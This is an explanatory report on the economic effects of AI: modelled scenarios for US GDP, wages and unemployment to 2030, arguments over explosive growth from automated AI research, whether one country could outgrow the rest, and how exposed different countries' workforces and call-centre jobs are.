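The division into two groups is crude. The website names nursing as a job that displaced programmers might take, but registered nurses belong to an occupational category that the paper counts as cognitive. If nursing and teaching grow as office work shrinks, many people could change jobs without leaving the cognitive group, and unemployment would be lower than in the model.

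### The three scenarios

The table shows the results for January 2030. GDP, wages and labour income are percentages above or below their path without AI.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDP | 0 | +1.6 | +8.3 | +32.4 |
| GDP growth, percent a year | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| Labour share, percent of income | 60.0 | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |
| Wage, cognitive occupations | 0 | +0.4 | −0.3 | −11.5 |
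| Wage, all other occupations | 0 | +1.1 | +5.9 | +33.6 |
| Total labour income | 0 | +0.6 | +1.4 | +0.5 |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers, percent | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 17.9 |
| Unemployment, all workers, percent | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |

The modest scenario would be hard to notice in the national statistics, since the extra GDP equals about ten months of ordinary growth. In the substantial scenario, the economy grows faster than at the height of the dot-com boom (4.7 percent in 1999), and the labour share falls almost as much in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980, but overall unemployment would still look ordinary. In the extreme scenario, unemployment rises above its peak after the 2008 financial crisis, which was slightly below 10 percent.

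Wages outside the cognitive occupations rise because AI doesn't do that work. Demand for buildings and wiring grows as the economy gets richer, and electricians become scarce relative to everything else.

The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so GDP figures from the next year will be little help in identifying which one the country is in. Korinek told Axios that the inputs will be more informative, because the next year or two will show how fast capabilities improve, how fast firms adopt AI and how much it saves them.

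### Labour income in the extreme scenario

In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, but the labour share is about 45 percent instead of 60 percent. Workers' total income therefore barely changes (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60), and virtually all of the extra GDP goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81 percent higher.

The total does not change, but cognitive occupations as a group earn 31 percent less, and other occupations gain nearly as much as they lose. Korinek and colleagues calculate that restoring the cognitive group's income would take about 9 percent of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare, and would still leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off. They add that no society has made transfers of that size in response to new technology.

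In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) says he thinks this overstates how hard the adjustment would be. He points out that a retiring accountant doesn't have to retrain as a nurse, because a young person can go into nursing instead of accounting. Governments have also paid large sums before. US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and Britain's compensation to slaveowners after abolition came to roughly 5 percent. Tabarrok ran the model over ten years instead of four and found that total labour income would need topping up only in the modest scenario.

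Retirement and new entrants would help over a decade but, as Tabarrok concedes, not much by 2030. The historical comparisons are weaker because both payments were temporary and smaller than 9 percent of GDP, while the cognitive group would need support every year. The ten-year run also assumes that physical work will not be automated until the mid-2030s, and Korinek and colleagues were unwilling to assume this beyond 2030.

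The near-perfect balance in labour income also results from the inputs. Korinek and colleagues reran the scenarios with different supplies of capital. This table covers the extreme scenario, and its last row is their labour shares multiplied by their GDP figures.

| Extra capital per 1 percent rise in rental price | 1% | 3% | 6% | Unlimited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDP | +21.3 | +32.4 | +37.2 | +43.3 |
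| Average wage | −9.2 | +9.7 | +18.3 | +30.1 |
| Labour share, percent | 41.2 | 45.2 | 46.9 | 49.1 |
| Total labour income | −17 | 0 | +7 | +17 |

The same AI could thus leave workers as a group a sixth poorer or a sixth richer. The average wage varies less in the substantial scenario, from 1.6 percent below its path without AI to 5.6 percent above it.

Compensating workers can be harder than in the extreme scenario, even when the economy grows. Korinek and colleagues also combined the substantial scenario's capabilities, adoption and gains with scarce capital, 90 percent automation, no new tasks and very slow job changes. In this case, GDP rose by 7.2 percent, but protecting the income of cognitive workers would have taken 84 percent of that increase.

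### How much unemployment depends on pay

The 17.9 percent unemployment rate rests on the assumption that cognitive pay closes half of its gap each year. Korinek and colleagues tested other speeds in the extreme scenario:

| Share of the pay gap left after a year | None | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive wage | −42.2 | −11.5 | −2.9 | +2.8 |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers, percent | 2.6 | 17.9 | 21.7 | 24.0 |
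| GDP | +36.6 | +32.4 | +30.5 | +29.2 |

If pay adjusts at once, nearly everyone keeps a job, but cognitive workers earn 42 percent less than they would have without AI. If pay hardly adjusts, a quarter of cognitive workers are out of work and the rest lose no pay. Employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, which points towards 90 percent, but pay for new hires moves almost one for one with productivity, which points towards faster adjustment. Without a better measurement of how quickly pay adjusts, the model can show that cognitive workers would lose heavily in this scenario, but not how much of the loss would appear as unemployment.

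### What the public expects

To compare their scenarios with public opinion, Korinek and colleagues had the polling firm Morning Consult survey 10,980 US adults in August 2026. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, ranging from writing routine business emails to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. They also estimated how widely people would use it, how much time it saves, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation. Korinek and colleagues turned each person's answers into inputs and ran the model on them; respondents did not forecast GDP themselves.

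The median respondent expects AI to handle six of the eight tasks by 2030 and people to use it for 40 percent of what it can do. About half of that use would be automation, and a displaced worker would take about eight months to find a new job. Only 3,259 people gave usable answers to all five questions, partly because a random part of the sample answered for 2027 instead of 2030. Among them, the median results were GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI and unemployment of 4.6 percent, almost the same as in the substantial scenario. Half of the GDP gains were between 3 and 19 percent.

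This is weak evidence that the public expects the substantial scenario. The survey had no questions on new tasks, capital supply or wage rigidity, so Korinek and colleagues used that scenario's values for them. The question about time saved was about "today's AI", which leaves out any improvement by 2030. People also gave lower estimates for their own jobs. Answers about the eight tasks imply that AI will be able to do 71 percent of cognitive work by 2030, but the median cognitive worker put the figure at 27 percent of their own hours. Using 27 percent would reduce the affected tasks to about 17 percent of the economy, below even the modest scenario.

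### What the model leaves out

Korinek and colleagues list rapid progress in robotics among their model's main omissions. Such progress would raise GDP further but erase much of the 34 percent pay rise in the other occupations and some of the job openings for displaced workers.

The model also calculates GDP from what the economy can produce and, as Fortune points out, doesn't account for whether anyone can buy it. People who lose their jobs spend less, so other people lose their jobs too. The extreme scenario therefore probably understates unemployment and overstates GDP. Before 2028 the omission may have the opposite effect, because building data centres adds to spending straight away.

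The model leaves out business cycles, financial crises and catastrophic risks. A collapse in AI investment would raise unemployment and reduce the additional capital that accounts for most of the GDP gain. Omitting catastrophic risks makes every scenario look better than it should, probably most of all the extreme scenario, which Anthropic says would likely require AI that improves itself.

The treatment of compute could push the results in either direction. The model has a single kind of capital, which includes both servers and office buildings. GDP and wages will be higher than the results show if suppliers can add chips faster than other capital, and lower if chips or electricity run short. The model also applies one depreciation rate, 5 percent a year, to all capital. At that rate, replacing worn-out capital takes up about 2.4 points of the 8.3 percent GDP gain in the substantial scenario.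 AI chips go out of date much faster, so a larger part of the gain would go into replacing them.

The model understates individual losses. In it, a programmer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, whereas studies find that displaced workers lose 10 to 20 percent of their pay. The model may also understate the return to capital, because it leaves out the link between fast growth and the return savers demand. Adding that link would probably reduce workers' share of the gain.

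### An AI company's model and its outside critics

Anthropic would profit from wide use of AI, and the estimate of tasks affected comes from its own data. Eighteen outside economists, including Acemoglu, David Autor and David Romer, commented on a draft. Anthropic says it did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. Their comments led to changes that matter for workers. In the model, owners of capital can now take a larger share of the gains, and pay in the two groups of occupations can diverge.

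Reviewers raised other objections that are still open. Some doubted that the occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. Some regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated what the data already show, and more than one reviewer argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

Moll, one of the reviewers, has since written with the economist Alex Imas against predictions of double-digit growth over the next decade. According to Fortune, he thinks such growth would require five things: automation that spreads faster than ever before, people who keep spending on what AI makes cheap, enough demand for all the new output, no major cyber incidents that destroy trust, and AI that automates its own research. The extreme scenario assumes the fast spread through its twentyfold increase in use. The model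 has no demand shortfalls or cyber incidents, and its assumed gain per task includes the gains from self-improving AI. Moll's list is therefore a fair account of what someone has to believe to consider the extreme scenario likely. It is less of an objection to the model, because the paper doesn't estimate how likely the scenario is.

The company's interest matters less here than it would for a single forecast, because anyone who distrusts an input, such as the 14 percent figure, can change it on the website and see the effect. Tabarrok was also able to rerun the code. The model's structure is harder to change, and it leaves out demand effects and catastrophic risks. Both omissions make fast AI progress look better.

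### Applying the model to a country that imports its AI

To use the model, another government would first have to replace the American data with its own figures for the share of cognitive jobs, the use of AI, the speed at which people find work and the growth it expects without AI. If a country matched the substantial scenario except that diffusion reached 20 percent instead of 40, its TFP gain would be halved to about 1.6 percent.

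The supply of capital would also be different in a small economy. One that can borrow as much as it likes at the world interest rate corresponds to the "unlimited" case, in which wages do best, but that case assumes that the world rate does not change. AI raises the demand for capital in the United States, where the net return rises from 6.5 to 8.3 percent in the extreme scenario. If it did so everywhere, a small country would have to pay a higher rate, and its workers would lose part of the wage advantage.

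The model would also need to include foreign owners and foreign suppliers. It divides income between labour and capital but does not distinguish domestic owners from foreign ones. Virtually all of the extra GDP in the extreme scenario is capital income, so if foreigners owned all the additional capital, the country's residents would be hardly richer than without AI, while its cognitive workers would still lose their jobs. The gain per task would have to be net of what foreign developers charge, and it would shrink if they raised their prices. For a country that sells office services abroad, the model would also need to include exports, which it currently omits, because foreign customers might buy AI instead.

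## Whether growth could accelerate sharply, and whether one country could pull ahead

The Anthropic Institute's model ends in 2030, before new research can add much to output. Over a longer period AI might raise the growth rate itself, and some people in the industry expect rates that no rich country has sustained. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* lists predictions of 10 to 15 percent a year from Dario Amodei and 30 percent or more from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, a period that included the spread of electrification, antibiotics, computers and the internet.

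The argument for much faster growth has three premises: AI replaces labour in production, AI replaces researchers, and its owners reinvest much of the extra output in more AI.

### Machines that build machines

Today a firm that buys more machines soon runs short of people to work with them, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory that they revised in 2025, examine what happens when machines can do the workers' jobs too. In the simplest case:

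output = A × machines + B × workers

A is what one machine produces in a year, and some of that output can be more machines. Suppose A is 0.5, owners put 30 percent of the machines' output into new machines, and 5 percent of machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows by 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 10 percent a year, and total output soon grows almost as fast, without extra workers or inventions. If engineers raise A to 1, growth rises to 25 percent. Each worker still earns B, so labour's share of income falls towards zero as output grows.

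This premise requires robots as well as office software. If AI could write code but not pour concrete, a shortage of builders would soon limit the number of new factories and data centres.

Land and minerals are also in fixed supply, but Trammell and Korinek doubt that this will stop growth soon. Natural resources account for less than 5 percent of income, and humanity uses less than one five-thousandth of the energy that sunlight delivers. In their model with a fixed supply of land, long-run growth equals TFP growth divided by one minus capital's share of income. With TFP growth of 1 percent a year and a capital share of one third, output grows by 1.5 percent a year. If machines replace labour and capital's share rises to 95 percent, output grows by 20 percent a year. Energy could still hold growth back for years, because firms can't easily replace it with other inputs at short notice.

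### When AI does the research

Economists describe research with an idea-production equation:

growth rate of technology = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

In this equation, A is the level of technology, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much a larger research force helps and is below one if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

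With human researchers, technology eventually grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate that ratio at about one third for the US economy, so research effort has to grow by about 3 percent a year to keep technology growing by 1 percent a year.

AI changes this because better technology also provides more researchers. If research effort rises in proportion to A, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), so growth keeps accelerating if λ is greater than β. The table uses a λ of 1 and an assumed first doubling time of one year.

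| β | λ/β | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 12 months | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | 7.9 months |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 3 | 0.33 | 12 months | 4 years | 16 years | 64 years |

With β at 0.8, the doubling times add up to less than eight years however many doublings there are, so technology becomes infinite on a definite date, which economists call a singularity. No real economy can reach it, so something the equation leaves out would have to end the acceleration.

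Estimates of λ/β vary enormously. Trammell and Korinek collect several:

- About one third for the whole economy.
- About three fifths after correcting for the falling average ability of researchers as the profession grew. AI developers could avoid that problem by running many copies of their best model.
- Above 1 for AI software. The computing needed for a given capability has roughly halved each year, while the number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly.
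- About 5 for semiconductors, if the chip industry gained nothing from progress elsewhere.

At one third, automating research alone would not sustain rapid growth, but it could still produce a burst of progress. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software matched the efficiency of the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. The world has about the same number of human researchers, and the stock of chips has been doubling every ten months.

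### Reinvesting the output

Reinvestment makes the condition easier to meet. Better technology raises output, part of the output pays for more chips, and the chips run more AI researchers. When capital can replace researchers, λ/β only has to exceed one minus capital's share of income. With capital's share at 0.4, the threshold is 0.6. If AI and robots took over enough work to raise the share to 0.8, the threshold would be 0.2, and even the economy-wide estimate of one third would exceed it. A similar feedback operated before the Industrial Revolution, when higher output fed more people, who had more ideas. Michael Kremer used a model of this feedback to explain why population growth accelerated over most of human history.

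*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI takes over all software research but only 5 percent of tasks in other sectors. When calibrated to recent trends in AI, the simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, by Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, gives rough odds, based on judgement rather than measurement, that each of three feedback loops could sustain acceleration on its own: 50 percent for AI improving its own software, 65 percent for AI designing better chips and 80 percent for AI helping to produce more chips.

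In GATE (2025), a model by Ege Erdil and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI, investment in compute increases the share of tasks AI can do. This raises output, which funds further investment. Trammell and Korinek group GATE with other partly speculative models in which AI could do nearly all research within several years, followed by rapid growth.

All these results depend on the assumption that more computing power produces more research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that in the benchmark model, enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, but in practice no number of weak researchers may be able to replace an excellent one. The paper therefore separates efficiency, the research AI produces per unit of compute, from capability, the share of research tasks it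 can do at all, because greater efficiency helps only with tasks AI can already do.

Experiments also take time, and some have to wait for the results of earlier ones. If that limits how much work can run in parallel, adding virtual researchers eventually stops helping. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that researchers need compute for experiments and data for training, and that either could run short. Lack of profit could also be a limit. If a better product appears every month, each inventor has only a month to recover the cost of an invention, and investors may stop funding new ones.

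### Why a few slow tasks can hold back the whole economy

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who also worked on the Anthropic Institute's model, accepts that AI will probably become extremely capable. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that growth will still accelerate slowly because production has weak links, tasks that hold back everything that depends on them. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. The idea draws on economist Michael Kremer's account of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because its rubber seals failed in the cold, however well its other parts worked.

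The elasticity of substitution measures how much weak links matter. At an elasticity of 0.5, the calculation is simple. Let s be the share of the economy's tasks that AI takes over, weighted by cost, and x the factor by which it multiplies their output. If the other tasks continue as before:

total output = 1 ÷ (s/x + 1 − s)

The table shows total output as a multiple of today's.

| Share of tasks automated | AI does 10 times as much | AI does 100 times as much | AI does an unlimited amount |
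| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | No limit |

If AI does half of all tasks, raising its output from ten times today's level to an unlimited amount increases total output by only a tenth. Software is about 2 percent of the US economy, so unlimited free software would make the country about 2 percent richer. Similarly, a desktop machine has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet economic growth stayed near 2 percent.

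The gains can still be large by ordinary standards. A doubling of output spread over twenty years would add about 3.5 points a year to growth. In the table, the people who used to do the automated tasks stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining half of the tasks and were equally productive there, output would quadruple. But in either case growth would return to its old rate once the change was complete.

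Jones's illustration gives a smaller gain. According to *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary by the managing editor of the journal that published his article, replacing all cognitive labour would raise GDP by 19 percent, even though that labour makes up half of economic inputs. In the general version of the formula, a gain of 19 percent implies an elasticity of about 0.2, while an elasticity of 0.5 would give a gain of 100 percent. Economists have estimated the elasticity between labour and capital at around 0.4 to 0.5, but nobody has measured the elasticity between human work and the work of a machine that can do almost everything.

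In both the weak-links argument and the explosive models, the limit on growth disappears when the last essential task is automated. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, simulate the approach to that point. If AI continues the pattern of automation since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post by an investor who heard Jones speak, reports growth of 13 percent by 2040 in the fastest case. The investor expects at least 30 percent because automation could come sooner than Jones assumes.

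Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to judge which tasks firms had automated in each year, so their historical estimates are uncertain. Their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people fell from 5 percentage points a year in the January 2026 version of the paper to 3 in the March version.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how quickly AI will take over the hardest tasks. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads fast enough. The historical record supports Jones, because no earlier technology removed all the weak links. But earlier technologies couldn't do research or learn new jobs, so the historical pace is a poor guide to AI that can do both. People may also choose to keep some tasks for humans, and Korinek suggests childcare, sport, religious services and the oversight of AI as examples. If customers insist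 on a human, these services will remain scarce, although this need not slow the production of everything else.

### Evidence from AI companies

By late 2026, AI companies had some evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research. METR, an independent evaluator, used internal company data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

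Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) describes an October report in which Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own work, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A month later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

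Even METR's result doesn't show that λ is greater than β. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes a feedback loop, in which AI helps to build better AI, from self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up without any growth in people or compute. Both companies have been adding compute. According to Korinek's Bank of England keynote, *Transformative AI* (2026), the computing power used to train frontier models grows more than fourfold a year, and the efficiency of their algorithms grows 2.5-fold. On those figures, about three fifths of the combined growth comes from extra computing power. The pace of progress could also double once and then stop rising. To establish self-sustaining acceleration, evaluators would have to see the pace keep rising while compute stayed the same.

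In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan question whether faster AI research would lead to faster economic growth. They accept that AI could automate AI research, but argue that the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Their argument is strongest for hospitals, courts and construction, where someone has to approve each change, and weaker for AI developers and new firms, which can organise around AI from the start.

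Trammell and Korinek found no sign in US data that growth was accelerating or that machines had become close substitutes for workers. This is only weak evidence against explosive growth, which could begin in research and show little sign in GDP figures beforehand.

### How a growth gap changes shares of world output

The Industrial Revolution shows how long a gap between countries can last. Income per person in Britain was about five times that of Mali in 1800 and is about 25 times as high today, according to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In January 2026 the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* raised the possibility of AI dividing countries similarly, and described the administration's plans for American dominance.

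The effect of a growth gap on shares is simple to calculate. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output. Suppose its economy grows by 15 percent a year, roughly the rate reached in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, while the rest of the world grows by 3 percent. After ten years US output is 4.05 times as large and everyone else's is 1.34 times as large:

US share = (0.25 × 4.05) ÷ (0.25 × 4.05 + 0.75 × 1.34) = 50 percent

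| Leader's growth | Growth elsewhere | Leader's share after 10 years | After 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 3% | 29% | 33% |
| 10% | 3% | 39% | 55% |
| 15% | 3% | 50% | 75% |
| 15% | 10% | 34% | 45% |

In the 15-against-3 case, a country that starts with 2 percent of world output and grows by 3 percent a year would have only 1.3 percent after ten years, although its output would be a third larger. These shares use constant prices. If the leader's extra output were mostly cognitive services that became very cheap, its share of world spending would rise by less.

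If growth accelerates, a gap between two economies could also widen by itself. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a self-described speculative essay by Tom Davidson, starts from a model in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose one self-contained economy produces 60 units and initially grows by 6 percent a year, while another produces 40 and grows by 4 percent. After ten years, the larger one produces 150 units and the smaller one 67. The larger one's share of their combined output rises from 60 percent to 69 percent after ten years and 86 percent after fifteen.

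### What would limit a lead

Trade undermines the model's assumption that every country grows alone. If other countries trade with one another, the United States, with 25 percent of world output, faces a bloc with 75 percent, and in this model the bloc grows faster. Forethought therefore concludes that a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world on its own. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

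The leader would also depend on imports, because no country makes every part of the semiconductor supply chain. An America cut off from ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, would have to rediscover decades of engineering. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. A government might accept that loss if output were doubling every year, since the setback would be short, but it would be much harder to accept at 15 percent growth. Separating gradually would reduce output less but give rivals time to adapt.

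Physical capital sets another limit. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) presents a model in which compute and robots become the main bottleneck once AI can do every essential task. A country that led in software would still need power stations, factories and machinery, most of which are in other countries. American AI might therefore teach workers in an existing German factory to build robots. America would earn money from the service, but the factory, robots and much of the know-how would be in Germany.

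Copying by rivals may be the hardest obstacle for a country trying to pull ahead. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting technologies invented elsewhere. AI offers new ways to catch up, because a rival can train its own model on the answers of a model it rents, or take apart an imported robot. Competitors can also learn from public announcements. When OpenAI showed in 2024 that its o1 model improved with more time to think, they learned which approach worked. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that leaks and spying would decline once AI systems rather than people held the important knowledge. That would protect research inside a data centre better than products sold abroad.

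A government could slow copying by banning exports, but its own economy would also grow more slowly. If open trade let the leader grow by 15 percent a year and others by 10, and a ban reduced those rates to 12 and 3, then after ten years the ban would give the leader 44 percent of world output instead of 34, but its economy would be 23 percent smaller than with open trade. American AI companies would lose foreign customers, perhaps to Chinese competitors, and would lobby against a ban. Davidson thinks a coalition of the United States and its allies is most likely to try this, by extending existing controls on chip exports to keep authoritarian countries out.

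Such a coalition might not hold together. If members with 51 percent of world output can leave the other 49 percent behind, a majority within the coalition could later do the same to its partners. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments might prevent this. A smaller ally would have to judge whether it would keep its access to AI once the leader no longer needed its market, factories or raw materials.

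## How exposed a country's workforce is

AI can change the work people do in a country long before it changes the country's share of world output. The number of workers it could affect depends mainly on which jobs they hold. Economists measure this with an exposure score, an estimate of how much of a job, or of a country's work, AI could do or speed up.

### How an exposure score is built

Researchers list an occupation's tasks, rate each one for how well AI could do it, and average the ratings, ideally weighting each task by the time it takes. Suppose an office clerk spends half the day updating records (rating 0.8), 30 percent of it answering enquiries (0.6) and the rest sorting post and setting up rooms (0.1):

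0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.60

A national score is the average over all occupations, weighted by the number of people in each. If shop assistants score 0.3 and farmers 0.1, two countries with the same three occupations can have very different totals:

| | Score | Share of jobs, Country A | Share of jobs, Country B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office clerks | 0.6 | 50% | 10% |
| Shop assistants | 0.3 | 30% | 20% |
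| Farmers | 0.1 | 20% | 70% |
| National exposure | | 0.41 | 0.19 |

Clerks in Country A and Country B are equally exposed, but Country B's overall exposure score is less than half of Country A's because most people in Country B farm.

Weighting by pay narrows the gap. If clerks earn four times as much as farmers, and shop assistants twice as much, the scores become 0.50 and 0.29. Headcounts suit a labour ministry that wants to know how many people AI could affect, while pay is the better weight for estimating output. The choice of weight matters most in poorer countries. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that white-collar work accounts for 61 percent of jobs and 74 percent of wages in the United States, but 14 percent of jobs and 30 percent of wages in India.

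Exposure scores also depend on how a study defines an exposed task. In a 2024 study, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed if AI could halve the time it took without lowering quality. About 19 percent of US workers had at least half of their tasks exposed by that test. A stricter test or a better AI model would change the figure even if people's work stayed the same.

A job's average exposure rating doesn't show how much the ratings vary between its tasks, so Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026) also consider that variation in *Disruption without Dividend?*, a working paper of the International Labour Organization (ILO). They treat a job as open to automation if AI could do nearly all of its tasks, as in many clerical jobs. They expect augmentation if AI could do some tasks well and others hardly at all, as with psychologists and office managers. This approach still leaves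 out how much skill the remaining tasks require, which David Autor and Neil Thompson think may be a better guide to pay. Workers may earn more if they keep only the hard tasks, but those left with only easy ones become simpler to replace.

### How exposure differs between countries

In a July 2026 study, Murugan and colleagues calculated national exposure scores for 141 countries by combining employment counts for 40 groups of occupations with exposure scores from the ILO. ILO researchers based their scores on a Polish list of nearly 30,000 tasks. They had 1,640 workers judge how far AI could automate a sample of about 2,900 tasks, asked experts to review the answers, and trained a model to rate the rest.

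Luxembourg, with its large finance industry, has the highest score, 0.37. Burundi has the lowest, 0.14. Subsistence farmers and others who live off the land contribute more than two thirds of Burundi's score, despite their low rating, because there are so many of them. Across all the countries, the share of white-collar jobs alone accounts for 91 percent of the variation in scores.

Women are more exposed than men in 126 of the 138 countries with separate figures, because they more often work in offices and shops. In the Philippines, women score 0.30 and men 0.22. In India, where a larger share of working women are in farming and household businesses, women score 0.20 and men 0.22.

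Murugan and colleagues tested the scores against data on AI use from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. A score 0.10 higher is associated with about twelve times as much use of Claude per person, and with about 20 percentage points more of the working-age population using generative AI. But the score added almost nothing to the prediction once they accounted for national income and the share of white-collar jobs, so a ministry without exposure scores could estimate likely AI use nearly as well from those two figures.

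The scores are also calculated as if an occupation involved the same tasks everywhere. Gmyrek and colleagues checked this with surveys of workers in 46 countries and found that people in poorer countries do less non-routine analytical work than people in the same occupation in richer ones. Standard scores therefore overstate exposure in poorer countries, and the true gap between Luxembourg and Burundi is probably wider than the published ratio of 2.6. Murugan and colleagues have no estimates for China or Canada because the ILO lacks detailed enough employment data for them.

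Gmyrek and colleagues' own count of 135 countries found that about 32 percent of jobs in high-income countries are exposed to AI, against 15 percent in low-income ones. Most of this difference comes from jobs open to automation. Jobs that AI could augment are spread more evenly, but many of the people who hold them can't use AI because they lack internet access. In Mali, 12 percent of jobs are exposed, but only a tenth of the people in those jobs have internet access, so AI could be of practical use in 1.2 percent of jobs. Office workers are better connected. In low-income countries, 72 percent of graduates in jobs open to automation have internet access. Poorer countries may therefore lose office jobs before they see much gain in productivity. The surveys behind these internet figures mostly measured access at home or for private use, which is only a rough guide to access at work.

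A country can also be exposed through its emigrants. Tajikistan's own score is 0.22, but it receives remittances equal to 48 percent of GDP, mostly from people working in Russia, which scores 0.30. Murugan and colleagues raise Tajikistan's score to 0.30 to account for remittances. That seems too high, since weighting the two scores by domestic income and remittances would give about 0.25. Using Russia's national score also assumes that Tajik migrants do the same mix of jobs as everyone else there.

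### Exposure, displacement and unemployment

Displacement happens when an employer needs fewer people because AI does some of their work. Whether exposure leads to displacement depends partly on demand. If an AI assistant lets customer-service staff resolve 15 percent more issues per hour and the number of issues stays the same, their employer needs 13 percent fewer staff hours. If lower prices bring in 15 percent more issues, it needs as many hours as before.

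Displaced workers count as unemployed only while they are out of work and looking for a job, so the unemployment rate leaves out those who go straight into worse-paid jobs and those who give up looking. To calculate an unemployment rate from displacement in their model of the US economy, Korinek and colleagues therefore had to assume how slowly people change occupations.

Employment can also fall without anyone losing a job. If 150 people leave a firm of 1,000 in a year and it hires only 100 replacements, it shrinks by 5 percent. The people affected are the 50 it would otherwise have hired, many of them probably young. Layoff figures won't include them, and the unemployment rate won't fully reflect the change because some will find other work or stay in education. The firm will still pay less payroll tax, as it would if it had laid off 50 staff.

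### The evidence from call centres

Call centres show how hard it is to tell these outcomes apart. Global call-centre employment is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) by Revelio Labs, a company that sells workforce data. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, but in none of the 62 before that. Yet Philippine contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing their total to 1.68 million, according to industry association figures cited by the economist J.C. Punongbayan in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

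Both sets of figures can be right. The global decline began in high-income countries, where companies may have cut staff at home while sending more work to Manila. The Philippine total also includes other outsourced office work, and it stops at the end of 2025. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, goes further and argues that AI is fuelling the industry's expansion (Rogelberg, *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*).

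Revelio Labs also found that call-centre employment in middle-income countries had stalled or shrunk, so relocation doesn't explain everything. Until ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, call-centre employment had moved in step with other office and administrative employment in the same countries. Since then it has fallen behind, while other white-collar employment has kept growing. A general slump in office hiring is therefore an unlikely cause, but causes specific to call centres, such as overexpansion during the pandemic, remain possible.

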